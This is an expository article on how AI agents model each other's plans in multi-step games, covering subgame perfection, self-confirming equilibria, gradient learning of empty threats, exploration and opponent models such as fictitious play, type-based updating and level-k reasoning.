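# How AI agents model each other's plans in multi-step strategic interactions

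## Plans, strategies and policies in games of several moves

AI agents are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They often interact with other agents by taking turns or acting repeatedly. Two negotiating programs exchange offers, a poker program bets against rivals who will bet after it, and competing shops' pricing algorithms adjust to each other's prices every day. In these multi-step strategic interactions, the value of an agent's move depends on what the others do later, which may in turn depend on that move.

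Game theory, the mathematical study of these situations, assumes that at every decision point a player works out what everyone would do from there on and picks the move with the best consequences. AI agents are instead trained by a learning procedure that adjusts a program over many games, favouring whatever earned more reward. This procedure does not require the program to work anything out when it chooses a move, but the program's behaviour may still match the game-theoretic solution. Researchers studying how AI agents model each other's plans investigate when this happens and what inside the agent is responsible.

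### The entry game

An entrant firm considers entering a market that an incumbent firm has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 4. If it enters, the incumbent chooses between a price war, which gives each firm −1, and sharing the market, which gives each firm 2. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) opens its chapter on games of several moves with the same story and slightly different payoffs.

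The game tree for this example starts at a decision point for the entrant, with one branch for each of its actions. The "enter" branch leads to a decision point for the incumbent, and every path through the tree ends in payoffs. An information set is a group of decision points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The incumbent sees the entry before it responds, so each decision point here is its own information set. When a poker player cannot see the rival's card, many decision points belong to the same information set.

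A strategy, in game theory, is a choice for every situation in which a player might have to move. The entrant can enter or stay out; the incumbent can fight or share in the event of entry. The incumbent has a strategy even if the entrant stays out and the incumbent never moves. Each pair of strategies leads to one pair of payoffs, with the entrant's first:

| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would share |
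|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A player's best response is a strategy that earns it the most given how the others play. The entrant's best response is to enter if the incumbent would share the market and to stay out if it would fight. Strategies may also involve chance. If the incumbent fights with probability q, entering earns the entrant −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q on average, which is negative when q exceeds two thirds.

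In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. Enter-and-share is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 2 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 2 to −1 by fighting. Stay-out-and-fight is also a Nash equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent, which never has to move, gets 4 whatever its strategy.

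But stay-out-and-fight relies on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 2 from not fighting. Stay-out-and-fight is still a Nash equilibrium because each strategy only has to be a best response from the start of the game, and planning a price war doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff when the entrant stays out.

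Backward induction removes the threat by solving the game from its last moves to its first, assuming the best choice at each. The incumbent moves last and shares, because 2 is more than −1. The continuation value of entry, which is the reward each firm can expect from that point to the end, is therefore 2. The entrant compares 2 with 0 and enters. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are best responses to each other from every point of the game onward, whether or not play reaches it. Stay-out-and-fight is not subgame perfect, because fighting is not the incumbent's best response to entry. The incumbent's decision is off-path in that equilibrium, meaning that it does not occur when the players follow the equilibrium; on-path decisions do occur. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, prove that every finite game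 in which players see all earlier moves has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, which they construct by backward induction.

Whether the threat is ruled out depends on what the incumbent can see. Suppose the incumbent had to choose between fighting and sharing before learning whether the entrant had come in, with the payoffs in the table unchanged. Its two decision points, one after each of the entrant's moves, would then form a single information set. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a subgame so that it must begin at a point the player can identify and cannot split an information set. When entry is hidden, the only subgame is the whole game, so stay-out-and-fight passes the test it failed before. Game theorists therefore use further tests for games with hidden information, which require specifying what each player believes about its position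 in the tree.

### Why a strategy holds more than a plan

A plan is what an agent intends to do at its coming moves, given what it expects the others to do. A strategy specifies a move for every situation in which the agent could have to choose. For example, the entry game could have one more move, in which the entrant responds to a fight by either holding on, which leaves both firms at −1 as before, or quitting, which leaves the entrant at −2 and gives the incumbent 3. An entrant that intends to stay out already has a complete plan, but its strategy must also include whether it would hold on or quit if it entered and the incumbent fought, even though staying out prevents that situation.

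The outcome of the game depends on the extra entry, even though it looks unnecessary. If the entrant would quit, the incumbent gets more by fighting (3 rather than 2), so the entrant should stay out. If the entrant would hold on, the incumbent does better to share, so the entrant should come in. The incumbent has to predict the entrant's last move before choosing its own, and the entrant has to anticipate that prediction. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore interpret this part of a strategy as the other player's belief about what would happen after a departure from the plan.

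The argument goes back to *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991), which holds that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan of action together with the considerations that make the plan optimal. Rubinstein attributes much confusion to game theorists who interpret a strategy only as a plan but apply the concept in a way that does not fit that interpretation. The lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein add two awkward consequences. First, it becomes odd to speak of a player "choosing" a strategy, since people do not normally choose their own beliefs, let alone someone else's. Second, in a game of three or more players, assigning each player one strategy assumes that all the others agree on what that player would do after a deviation.

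Backward induction can also require agents to hold implausible beliefs. In the chain-store game, an incumbent with branches in many cities faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another, and everyone sees what happened earlier. If the last entrant comes in, the incumbent shares the market, because it has no later entrants to deter. Fighting in the previous city would therefore change nothing, so the incumbent shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier city, so every entrant comes in. But the equilibrium requires the next entrant to expect sharing even if the incumbent has fought in city after city. Osborne and Rubinstein find this unappealing when there are many cities, because a run of fights seems like a reason to expect another. An agent that learns to predict rivals from their past behavior would also expect another fight.

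Later work separates plans from strategies further. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) deals with players who do not know all the options in the game. They cannot plan for moves they have not conceived of, so a strategy is interpreted through other players' beliefs about it. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, distinguish a player's behaviour from its plan, which they define as the player's beliefs about its own behaviour. A player may then fight intentionally or by mistake, and its opponent has to judge which it was before revising its expectations. Battigalli and De Vito recover backward induction by assuming that players plan optimally, expect each other's later moves to match their plans, and all believe this of one another.

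### Rational play without the unreached decisions

An analysis can also leave out decisions that the players never reach. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) suggested that a strategy might be both a description of what one player does and a conjecture in the other player's mind. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Bonanno, 2022) separates actual moves from beliefs, and describes only the moves that players make and the beliefs they hold when they make them.

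Part of the case for this is that theories of rationality differ about choices that are never reached. Bonanno borrows an example from the game theorist Andrés Perea in which player 1 either ends the game or lets it continue to a round where both players choose simultaneously. Under backward induction, player 2 considers only what is rational from that round onward. Under forward induction, player 2 asks what player 1 could have hoped to gain by continuing, and chooses differently as a result. Both theories predict that player 1 ends the game at once, so they differ only over a choice that nobody makes. Bonanno doubts that a general theory could settle what player 2 would choose, or that it needs to.

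In Bonanno's models, a player has beliefs only when its turn actually comes. It then has beliefs about what will follow each available action. The player is rational unless the worst result it considers possible from some other action is better than the best it considers possible from the action it takes. Play is self-confirming when every player who moves is rational, is certain of what will follow each of its actions, and sees nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

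An entrant that expects a fight rationally stays out, so it never sees evidence that could correct its expectation. Because the incumbent never moves, it has no beliefs or strategy in the model. Staying out is therefore self-confirming play, and so is entry followed by sharing. The empty threat can still deter entry, but it is now a belief held by the entrant rather than an intention of the incumbent.

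To rule it out, one has to restrict what the entrant may believe. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018) requires the first player to believe that whoever moves next would be rational, have no false beliefs, be certain of what follows, and believe the same of the player after that, and so on down the tree. An entrant with these beliefs expects the incumbent to share the market, and so enters. If the players' actual moves and beliefs also meet these requirements, the possible outcomes are exactly those of backward induction.

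In three-player games, players can keep mistaken expectations that no Nash equilibrium allows. Bonanno (2022) discusses a game in which two players each move sensibly given what they expect a third to do, but their expectations contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Neither finds out, because the third player never gets to move.

Bonanno's reluctance to make claims about decisions that are never reached seems reasonable when the players are people, because nobody can send them back to play the same game from a different first move. But an experimenter can put a program in the unreached situation and record what it does.

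### Trained policies

A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that assigns probabilities to an agent's actions based on its observations. π(a | h) is the probability of action a after the history h of everything the agent has observed and done. Garrido-Merchán equates a policy with what game theorists call a behavioural strategy, which gives a probability distribution over actions at each information set. This assumes that the agent remembers its history. A network that receives only the current observation cannot tell apart some situations that a player with a full record would distinguish, so it faces a different game.

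Agents usually acquire a policy through reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm changes the network so that behaviour with a higher total reward becomes more likely. This is policy-level learning, which adjusts a whole policy according to the reward it earns, without reasoning at each decision point. In plan-level reasoning, an agent chooses a move by working out what it and the others would do from that point on, as the entrant does in backward induction. Some programs do part of this explicitly through look-ahead, computing the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one.

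The two routes can lead to the same behaviour. Much of reinforcement learning rests on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy must also be optimal from every later situation onward. Garrido-Merchán treats subgame perfection as the same requirement in different terms. An incumbent that had learned from experience that sharing is worth 2 and fighting −1 would share, without analysing threats. The requirement applies to optimal policies, however, and whether training produces a policy that meets it at decisions that rarely occur is a separate question for the theory of learning.

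The network still produces probabilities for such decisions. Suppose that no entrant ever came in during training, and that the incumbent's policy puts a probability of 0.8 on fighting after entry. Against this policy, an entrant loses 0.4 on average, so staying out is a best response. In game theory, the 0.8 would be the incumbent's threat, but here it may only reflect how the network was initialized and what it learned elsewhere.

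Many agents learn through self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary one-agent learning problem, and its best response is the policy that gets the most reward. When all the agents learn at once, each agent's problem changes as the others' policies change. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two copies of a simple learning rule that play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Their current strategies keep cycling, and only the average over 20,000 rounds comes close to playing each move a third of the time. An agent can also exploit the fact that others are learning by acting to change what they learn to do, which is called opponent shaping.

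An opponent model is an agent's representation of how another agent, whether a rival or a partner, will act. It can be as simple as how often an incumbent has fought in the past. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to infer what another agent believes and wants, and to use that to predict its behaviour. The difference matters when circumstances change. If a new law made price wars profitable, an entrant relying on the incumbent's past behaviour would be misled, but one that assumed the incumbent wanted profit could work out its new response.

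It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is reasoning about its opponent or following a learned response. In another version of the entry game, Garrido-Merchán makes the entrant strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and hides its type from the incumbent. Both types enter. The incumbent shares, because fighting would earn it 0.2 on average and sharing earns 1. If fewer than a third of entrants were strong, it would fight. An incumbent trained against this population could come to share as though it had considered both types, when it had only learned the response that earned more against that mixture. With a different enough mixture in training, it would learn a different response, even if each type of entrant behaved the same way.

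An agent's observed policy may not show whether it follows a plan that takes account of others' plans. Entry followed by sharing is the backward-induction outcome, but two networks with only habits that happened to be rewarded could produce it too. Watching more rounds of the same game would not settle the question, but changing the game might. If an experimenter tells the entrant that a fight now earns the incumbent 3 instead of −1, an entrant that works through the incumbent's choice should stay out at once, whereas one that relies on habit should need a few losses first. The experimenter can also force an entry on an incumbent that has never faced one and observe its response. Researchers with access to the network can search it for a representation of the other firm's next move, alter that representation, and see whether the network's choice changes. None of these tests is conclusive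 alone. For example, a network trained on thousands of entry games with different payoffs might also switch at once because it has learned which payoffs go with which move.

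## Theory: what training on total reward leaves undecided

Reinforcement learning evaluates a policy by its return, the average total reward it earns from the start of the game. A decision that never comes up adds nothing to this average, so a policy can earn the highest possible return and still make a terrible choice at a point that play never reaches. Bellman's principle is stricter because it requires the best choice at those points too.

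The difference hardly matters for an agent acting alone. A delivery robot loses nothing by having a bad plan for a corridor it never enters. In a game, however, agents choose moves based on what would happen in situations they might avoid. The incumbent in the entry game earns 4 if its readiness to fight keeps the entrant out, but only 2 if the entrant enters and they share the market.

### Two firms that learn by gradient

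Let p be the probability that the entrant comes in, and f the probability that the incumbent fights if it does. The entrant earns 2 − 3f on average when it comes in, so its return is p(2 − 3f). The incumbent's return is 4(1 − p) + p(2 − 3f), which simplifies to 4 − 2p − 3pf.

In plain gradient learning, each firm repeatedly adjusts its probability slightly in the direction that raises its return, treating the other firm's probability as fixed. The entrant's return has slope 2 − 3f in p, so entry becomes more common when f is below two thirds and rarer when f is above it. The incumbent's return has slope −3p in f, so fighting becomes less likely until entry stops, but the change slows as entry gets rarer.

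Suppose the firms start with an entry probability of p = 0.5 and a fighting probability of f = 0.9. The slopes are −0.7 for p and −1.5 for f, so both probabilities fall, and f falls faster. p drops to about 0.44 by the time f reaches two thirds, and then rises. When f reaches 0, p is 0.8 and still rising. The firms end up at the backward-induction outcome, with certain entry and no fighting.

Now suppose they start at p = 0.05, with f = 0.9 as before. Entry still falls at a rate of 0.7, but fighting falls at only 0.15. Entry stops when f has dropped to about 0.895. From then on, the incumbent's slope is zero and the entrant has a reason to stay out, so the threat remains permanently.

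We can calculate in advance which of these will happen. When the steps are very small, 9p² and (3f − 2)² change at the same rate, 18p(2 − 3f), so their difference stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. For a starting f above two thirds, the firms therefore unlearn the threat if p starts above f − 2/3 and keep it if p starts below. With f = 0.9, the dividing line is p = 0.233, or about 0.117 if the incumbent takes steps four times as large as the entrant's. The payoffs are the same in every case, so the outcome depends on how the policies were initialized and how fast each firm learns.

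The incumbent is better off when the threat persists, but its slope does not reflect this benefit because it is calculated with p held fixed. An incumbent that accounted for its effect on a learning entrant might fight deliberately, which is an example of opponent shaping.

In practice a policy rarely reaches a probability of exactly zero. A network usually computes a score, which a logistic function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Gradient learning on the scores slows down as the entry probability p gets small, so entry never quite stops. Starting from p = 0.05 and f = 0.9, the threat eventually disappears under this rule. But if each step is 0.01 times the slope, f takes about 19,000 updates to fall to two thirds, while p drops to about 0.011. If training ended after 10,000 updates, the incumbent would still fight with a probability of about 0.79, and the result would look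 much like the case in which the threat is permanent.

NashConv, a standard test for equilibrium that Garrido-Merchán recommends, would not detect the problem. It adds up how much each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. At p = 0 and f = 0.895, the entrant can't gain by entering and the incumbent can't gain by sharing, so NashConv is 0. If the evaluator started the game just after an entry, the incumbent could gain about 2.7 by sharing.

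### Trembling hands

Suppose the entrant must enter at least 1% of the time, and each update moves a probability by 0.01 times the slope. Starting from p = 0.05 and f = 0.9, the probability of entry, p, quickly falls to 0.01 and stays there while the probability of fighting, f, falls by 0.0003 per update. After roughly 760 updates, f drops below two thirds and entry becomes profitable. Fighting disappears about 165 updates later.

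| Start | Lowest p | Final p | Final f | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, f = 0.9 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | about 70 |
| p = 0.05, f = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 8 |
| p = 0.05, f = 0.9, with p at least 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | about 950 |

Game theorists use a similar idea to rule out empty threats. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection, in which players occasionally make each possible move by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of mistake probabilities shrinking to zero, every player's strategy remains a best response. Stay-out-and-fight fails this test. If the entrant comes in by mistake with probability 0.01, the incumbent averages 3.95 by planning to fight and 3.98 by planning to share. The gap is three times the probability of a mistake, so sharing is better however rare the mistakes are.

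Garrido-Merchán grades the correspondences between games and Markov decision processes, the standard model of a single agent whose actions affect its rewards and its next situation. Some are identities, where the two fields use different names for the same thing, as with subgame perfection and Bellman's principle. Others are exact reductions, where a theorem translates one problem into the other and preserves the solutions. The rest are analogies, which fail under conditions that one can state. Trembling-hand perfection and robustness to noise are only analogous, so an agent trained with random exploration may not end up at a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

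One reason for caution is that the definition covers only whether a strategy remains a best response, not how long a learner takes to find it. As the 760 updates show, the incumbent has proportionally less incentive to change when mistakes are less likely.

The kind of noise also matters. An agent using ε-greedy exploration makes a random move with a fixed probability ε, while one using Boltzmann exploration makes a move less often the more it expects to lose by it. Garrido-Merchán links Boltzmann exploration to proper equilibrium, a stricter form of trembling-hand perfection in which mistakes that lead to larger losses are rarer. In the entry game, Boltzmann exploration makes severe threats hard to unlearn because the entrant rarely tests them. At a Boltzmann temperature of 0.1, an entrant that expects to lose 0.7 by entering does so about once in 1,100 games. If it is certain of a fight,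 it enters about once in 22,000.

A more encouraging result applies to agents that choose noisy best responses, favouring better moves without always making the best one. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) note in a review of learning in games that, as the noise shrinks, such play cannot approach an equilibrium in weakly dominated strategies. Fighting is weakly dominated, since it never earns the incumbent more than sharing and earns less if the entrant comes in. If entry never happens, fighting and sharing earn the same, so a noisy best-responder picks each half the time. That makes f = 0.5, at which entry is profitable, so the entrant doesn't stay out.

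Gradient learners, by contrast, leave the probabilities of two options unchanged when both earn the same reward. Many training methods add a bonus for random behaviour, but this doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because programs usually compute the bonus only for situations that came up in training.

### Opponents that are also learning

Each firm's best policy also changes as the other firms learn, which further complicates the gradient calculation. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary because the same action in the same situation brings different rewards at different times. As Garrido-Merchán points out, the usual guarantees that a single learner will converge assume fixed opponents, so they no longer apply.

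Old experience then becomes misleading. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of earlier games. Suppose that, of the stored games in which the entrant entered, three quarters date from when f was 0.9 and one quarter from after the incumbent had stopped fighting. The average reward for entry is 0.75 × (−0.7) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.025, so the entrant stays out, although entry would now earn it 2. The average is not corrected because the entrant no longer adds games in which it enters.

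A common remedy is to train with a critic, a network that estimates returns from all the agents' actions together. Garrido-Merchán argues that this makes the estimates meaningful for any given set of policies, but the policies keep changing and the stored games still come from earlier versions.

Garrido-Merchán discusses a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which shows that no smooth learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and the others' current play, without knowing the others' payoffs. The theorem does not cover rules with memory and randomness, some of which do reach equilibrium in wide classes of games. But even a rule that converges may reach an equilibrium like stay-out-and-fight.

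### Beliefs that play never tests

In the cases so far, the incumbent's policy would carry out its threat to fight. But the entrant can also stay out because it wrongly expects a fight, as in Bonanno's self-confirming play.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined this situation in general terms. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct at every decision point that is reached. Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be correct at every decision point, reached or not. Fudenberg and Levine had in mind players who learn by seeing what their opponents do. These players don't see what their opponents would have done at decision points that were not reached, so experience need not correct mistaken beliefs about those points.

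An entrant is more likely to discover an optimistic mistake than a pessimistic one. If it wrongly expects the incumbent to share the market, it will enter, lose money and learn. If it wrongly expects a fight, it can go on being wrong, because it stays out and never sees how the incumbent would respond. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, make the same point about governments, which get evidence of their mistake when they adopt a bad policy but not when they reject a good one.

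In the entry game, the entrant's mistake leads to the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, stay-out-and-fight. With three players, the outcome of such mistakes may not match any Nash equilibrium, as the earlier case of contradictory expectations showed. In the standard example, from Fudenberg and David Kreps, a third player moves only if one of the others departs from the usual path, and can't tell which of them did.

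For instance, two firms have a contract. Firm 1 decides whether to keep it or break it, and if firm 1 keeps it, firm 2 faces the same decision. If both keep it, each earns 1. If either breaks it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one firm and 0 to the other, without knowing who broke the contract. The arbitrator earns the same either way.

Suppose firm 1 expects the arbitrator to favour firm 2, and firm 2 expects the arbitrator to favour firm 1. Both keep the contract, the arbitrator never moves, and neither firm sees anything that contradicts its belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, both firms would have to be right about the arbitrator. If the arbitrator favours firm 1 with probability λ, firm 1 earns 3λ by breaking the contract, so it keeps the contract only if λ is at most 1/3. Firm 2 earns 3(1 − λ) by breaking the contract, so it keeps the contract only if λ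 is at least 2/3. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no Nash equilibrium has both firms keeping the contract for certain.

Different beliefs within a population can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Levine allow several agents in the same role to hold different beliefs, each consistent with what that agent has seen. If many entrants face incumbents that always share, those that have entered before will keep entering, while others may stay out because they expect a fight. No Nash equilibrium of the entry game has this mixture, because an entrant that knew the incumbent shares would always enter.

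Trained agents may not have explicit beliefs, but Fudenberg and Levine point out that a learner that tracks only the reward from each of its actions can get stuck in much the same way. Explicit Bayesian updating doesn't solve this problem either. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) shows that estimates for strategies the players don't use can stay wrong forever.

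An entrant that knew the other side's payoffs could rule out a fight without ever entering. In 1999 Fudenberg, Levine and Eddie Dekel developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players reason this way about moves they haven't seen. It gives the backward-induction answer in games with two stages and no hidden information. In longer games it may not, because an unexpected move can make a player doubt its beliefs about its opponent's payoffs. This resembles the problem in the chain-store game, where a run of fights is a reason to expect another. An agent learning from its own total reward doesn't reason from its opponent's payoffs unless it also has a model of what its opponent wants.

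### What networks do in unfamiliar situations

In the gradient calculation, the incumbent had a separate number for its response to entry, and that number stayed fixed once entry stopped. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so its off-path behaviour depends on how it generalises: learning in one situation changes what it does in others, including some that never come up.

Suppose the incumbent operates in two markets and its network responds to entry in the same way in both. In the first, as before, entry happens with probability p and fighting earns the incumbent 3 less than sharing. In the second, entry happens with probability r whatever the incumbent does, and fighting earns it 1 more than sharing. The slope for the shared probability of fighting is r − 3p. Once entry stops in the first market, the slope is r, and the incumbent becomes more and more likely to fight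 in both markets. If fighting earned less than sharing in the second market, the incumbent would unlearn its threat in the first even with no entry there. Most networks would distinguish between the markets to some degree, which would weaken the effect but not necessarily remove it.

Threats that support cooperation can drift in the same way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player that defects alone earns 5 and its partner gets 0. Suppose each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. Garrido-Merchán calculates that permanent cooperation is then worth 7.5, and defecting against a partner that punishes with permanent defection is worth 6.5. If the partner instead punishes with probability q and otherwise lets both return to cooperation, a single defection is worth 9.5 − 3q, so cooperation holds only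 if q is at least two thirds. But while both players cooperate, neither punishes, so training doesn't maintain q. Changes elsewhere in the network could lower it, and nobody would notice until a player defected.

Experiments show that trained agents can perform worse when an opponent acts in unfamiliar ways. *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Xie, et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which three slow predators chase a faster prey. The researchers trained all four agents, recorded expert games, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to control the predators by imitating the recordings. In testing, they replaced some of the prey's moves with random ones. The predators scored worse as the share of random moves grew, even though a prey moving at random isn't trying to escape.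 The predators' original policies did worse than the transformer.

Li and Xie attribute the transformer's advantage to its ability to generalise. This is plausible, but the two kinds of predator differed in training as well as architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They then trained a transformer that predicts its opponent's next action and uses the prediction to choose its own. In imitation of self-confirming equilibrium, its training rewards predictions that match the opponent's recorded actions and choices that suit those predictions. It coped better with changed opponents than earlier methods did, but training can only correct predictions about situations that appear in the recordings.

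### Does exploration solve the problem?

Exploration during training solves this problem in the basic entry game, provided that it continues for long enough, because agents then also encounter off-path situations. Fudenberg and Levine explain that players who experiment enough along the usual path of play learn what happens one step away from it, and in two-stage games without hidden information this leads to backward induction.

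But many training programs reduce exploration over time, and then the total amount of exploration matters. In the example with p held at 0.01, the incumbent took about 760 updates to become willing enough to share, or an average of 7.6 forced entries if each update represents one game. If the minimum instead shrinks by 0.2% at every update once p reaches 0.01, the forced entries add up to only 5, however long training lasts. In that case f settles near 0.74 and the entrant stays out. If the minimum shrinks by 0.1%, the forced entries add up to 10, which is enough to remove the threat.

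Decisions further from the usual path are much harder to reach. Suppose that after the incumbent shares, the entrant can either keep to its half of the market, which gives both firms 2, or expand aggressively, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent −2. The entrant should keep to its half. But if its untrained policy expands with probability 0.9, sharing earns the incumbent −1.6 on average. The incumbent therefore prefers to fight, which earns it −1, and the entrant stays out. If each firm explores 1% of the time, the entrant practises its last decision once in 10,000 games. With the same step size as before, it needs about 150,000 updates before the incumbent does better by sharing. Fudenberg and Levine similarly conclude that rational learners, even very patient ones, can keep false beliefs about play two or more steps off the path, because experimenting at points that rarely come up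 has little value.

Exploration by one agent at a time can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that each decide whether to grant foreign investors a monopoly. A country and its investor together gain 3 from investment under a monopoly and 4 without one. If only one country refuses to grant monopolies, investors put everything into the other, so refusing looks disastrous. If both refused, investors would still come and each country would do better. But when each country independently refuses 10% of the time, only 1% of the data show what happens when both refuse.

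Sometimes noise in a partner's choices leads agents to a worse equilibrium. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents receive the same payoff, which is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, the payoff is −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner that is still choosing at random, the three actions have average payoffs of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Each agent therefore learns to choose the third action, and both receive 4 instead of 10.

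Shared weights further weaken the case for exploration. In the two-market example, the slope for fighting is r − 3p. If exploration keeps p at 0.01 and the entry rate in the other market, r, is 0.05, the slope is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The incumbent therefore becomes more likely to fight, even though entries continue in the first market and each one costs it money.

In large games, random exploration covers only a tiny part of the game tree. An opponent looking for weaknesses can steer play through a long series of moves towards a position that exploration would almost never produce. This happened to Go programs that were otherwise stronger than any human.

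## Theory: agents that forecast each other and respond

An agent with an opponent model can predict the result of a move it has never made, as long as the model predicts how the other agent would respond to that move. For example, a firm that has never entered a market could evaluate entry without risking a price war. But the quality of its choice depends on the model's accuracy, and models differ in what they assume about the other agent and how much computation they take.

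*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys models that predict another agent's next action, goal or type of behaviour. An agent can use a predicted action when planning its own moves ahead, or use a predicted type of behaviour to choose a strategy it prepared in advance.

### Counting past moves

The simplest opponent model is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the probabilities of the next action, and plays a best response to them. An entrant that has seen the incumbent fight seven of ten entries estimates q = 0.7, expects to earn 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 from entering, and stays out.

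Fictitious play needs only one counter per action, but it assumes that the other player draws its moves from the same distribution in every round. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and the first wins when they match. If the second player simply alternates, the first player's estimate of the chance of heads stays near one half, and it gains nothing from the pattern. If the first player instead keeps separate counts for each outcome of the previous round, it soon wins every time. With two actions each, conditioning on one previous round takes four sets of counts, and conditioning on five takes 1,024, most of which would fill up very slowly.

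Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when a model leaves out something the other agent's decisions depend on. A richer model doesn't necessarily solve this, because it is harder to learn. For example, an agent can model its opponent as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states, but fitting one to observed play is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

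### Updating over a set of types

Type-based models start from a list of complete policies, called types, that the other agent might be following. The agent gives each type a prior probability. After each move it multiplies the type's weight by the probability that the type gave to that move, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × π(first move | type) × π(second move | type) × …

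Here π is the type's policy, which may also depend on all earlier events. Suppose an aggressive type of incumbent fights 90% of entries, another type fights 20%, and the entrant considers them equally likely. The entrant predicts a fight with probability 0.55 and expects to earn 0.35 by entering. If the incumbent fights, the entrant raises its probability that the incumbent is aggressive to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. It now predicts a fight with probability 0.77 and expects to lose 0.32 by entering again.

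An entrant that considers only the next encounter therefore stays out. If it plans for four or more encounters and weights them equally, it does better to enter, because a peaceful response would suggest that later entries will be profitable. To recognize this, it has to consider how the response would change its beliefs.

Some planners save computation by keeping their beliefs about other agents' types fixed while they look ahead. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines one such program, HBA, which looks several rounds ahead. Even with fixed beliefs, the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If two agents have two actions each, five rounds can unfold in 1,024 ways and ten in more than a million.

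The researchers ran HBA on 78 repeated games with ten different methods of setting the prior. In each match it had ten candidate types, including the true one. HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. But when it played against opponents that were learning about it, the prior still affected its payoffs thousands of rounds later. The prior influenced HBA's first moves, which influenced what the opponent learned and therefore how the rest of the game was played. Looking further ahead reduced the effect in some cases and increased it in others.

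### Recognising a plan

Plan recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve. A common method searches a library of plans, each a sequence of actions leading to a goal, for those that explain the agent's actions so far. If a firm rents a warehouse in a rival's city, it may intend to enter that market or just want a shorter supply route. If it then hires a local sales team, entry becomes the better explanation.

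The plan library has to contain the agent's real plan, and an agent may pursue several plans at once. If each of ten observed actions could belong to either of two plans, there are 1,024 ways to assign the actions to the plans. Albrecht and Stone note that the number of hypotheses often grows exponentially when plans are built from complex hierarchies of actions.

Unlike a type, a recognised plan doesn't show how the firm would respond if the incumbent cut its prices first. The observer could work this out from the firm's goal, but that takes more computation and assumes that the firm plans well.

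### Models that contain other models

When one agent predicts another, the other may be predicting it too. In a recursive model, the first agent's model of the second includes the second's model of the first, with this nesting continuing to some limit. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds optimally to level 0, a level-2 player responds optimally to level 1, and so on.

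Suppose two players take turns to either stop a game or let it continue, for up to six moves. Whoever stops at move n earns n + 1 and the other earns n − 1. If neither stops, both earn 5. Level-0 players always continue. A level-1 first player expects this and stops at move 5. A level-2 second player expects the first player to stop at move 5 and so stops at move 4. By the same reasoning, a level-3 first player stops at move 3, a level-4 second player stops at move 2, and a level-5 first player stops immediately, which is also the backward-induction solution.

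More levels of reasoning are not always better. Against a level-0 partner, the level-5 player earns 2 when it could have earned 6. Learners known as k-ToM, after theory of mind, therefore estimate the other player's depth of reasoning from its behaviour. A 0-ToM learner tracks the probability of the opponent's next action and assumes that this probability can change over time. A 1-ToM learner assumes that it faces a 0-ToM learner and infers how quickly that opponent learns and how randomly it acts. A 2-ToM learner also infers whether its opponent is 0-ToM or 1-ToM. Researchers use k-ToM learners as test opponents for language models because the learners' depth of reasoning is known.

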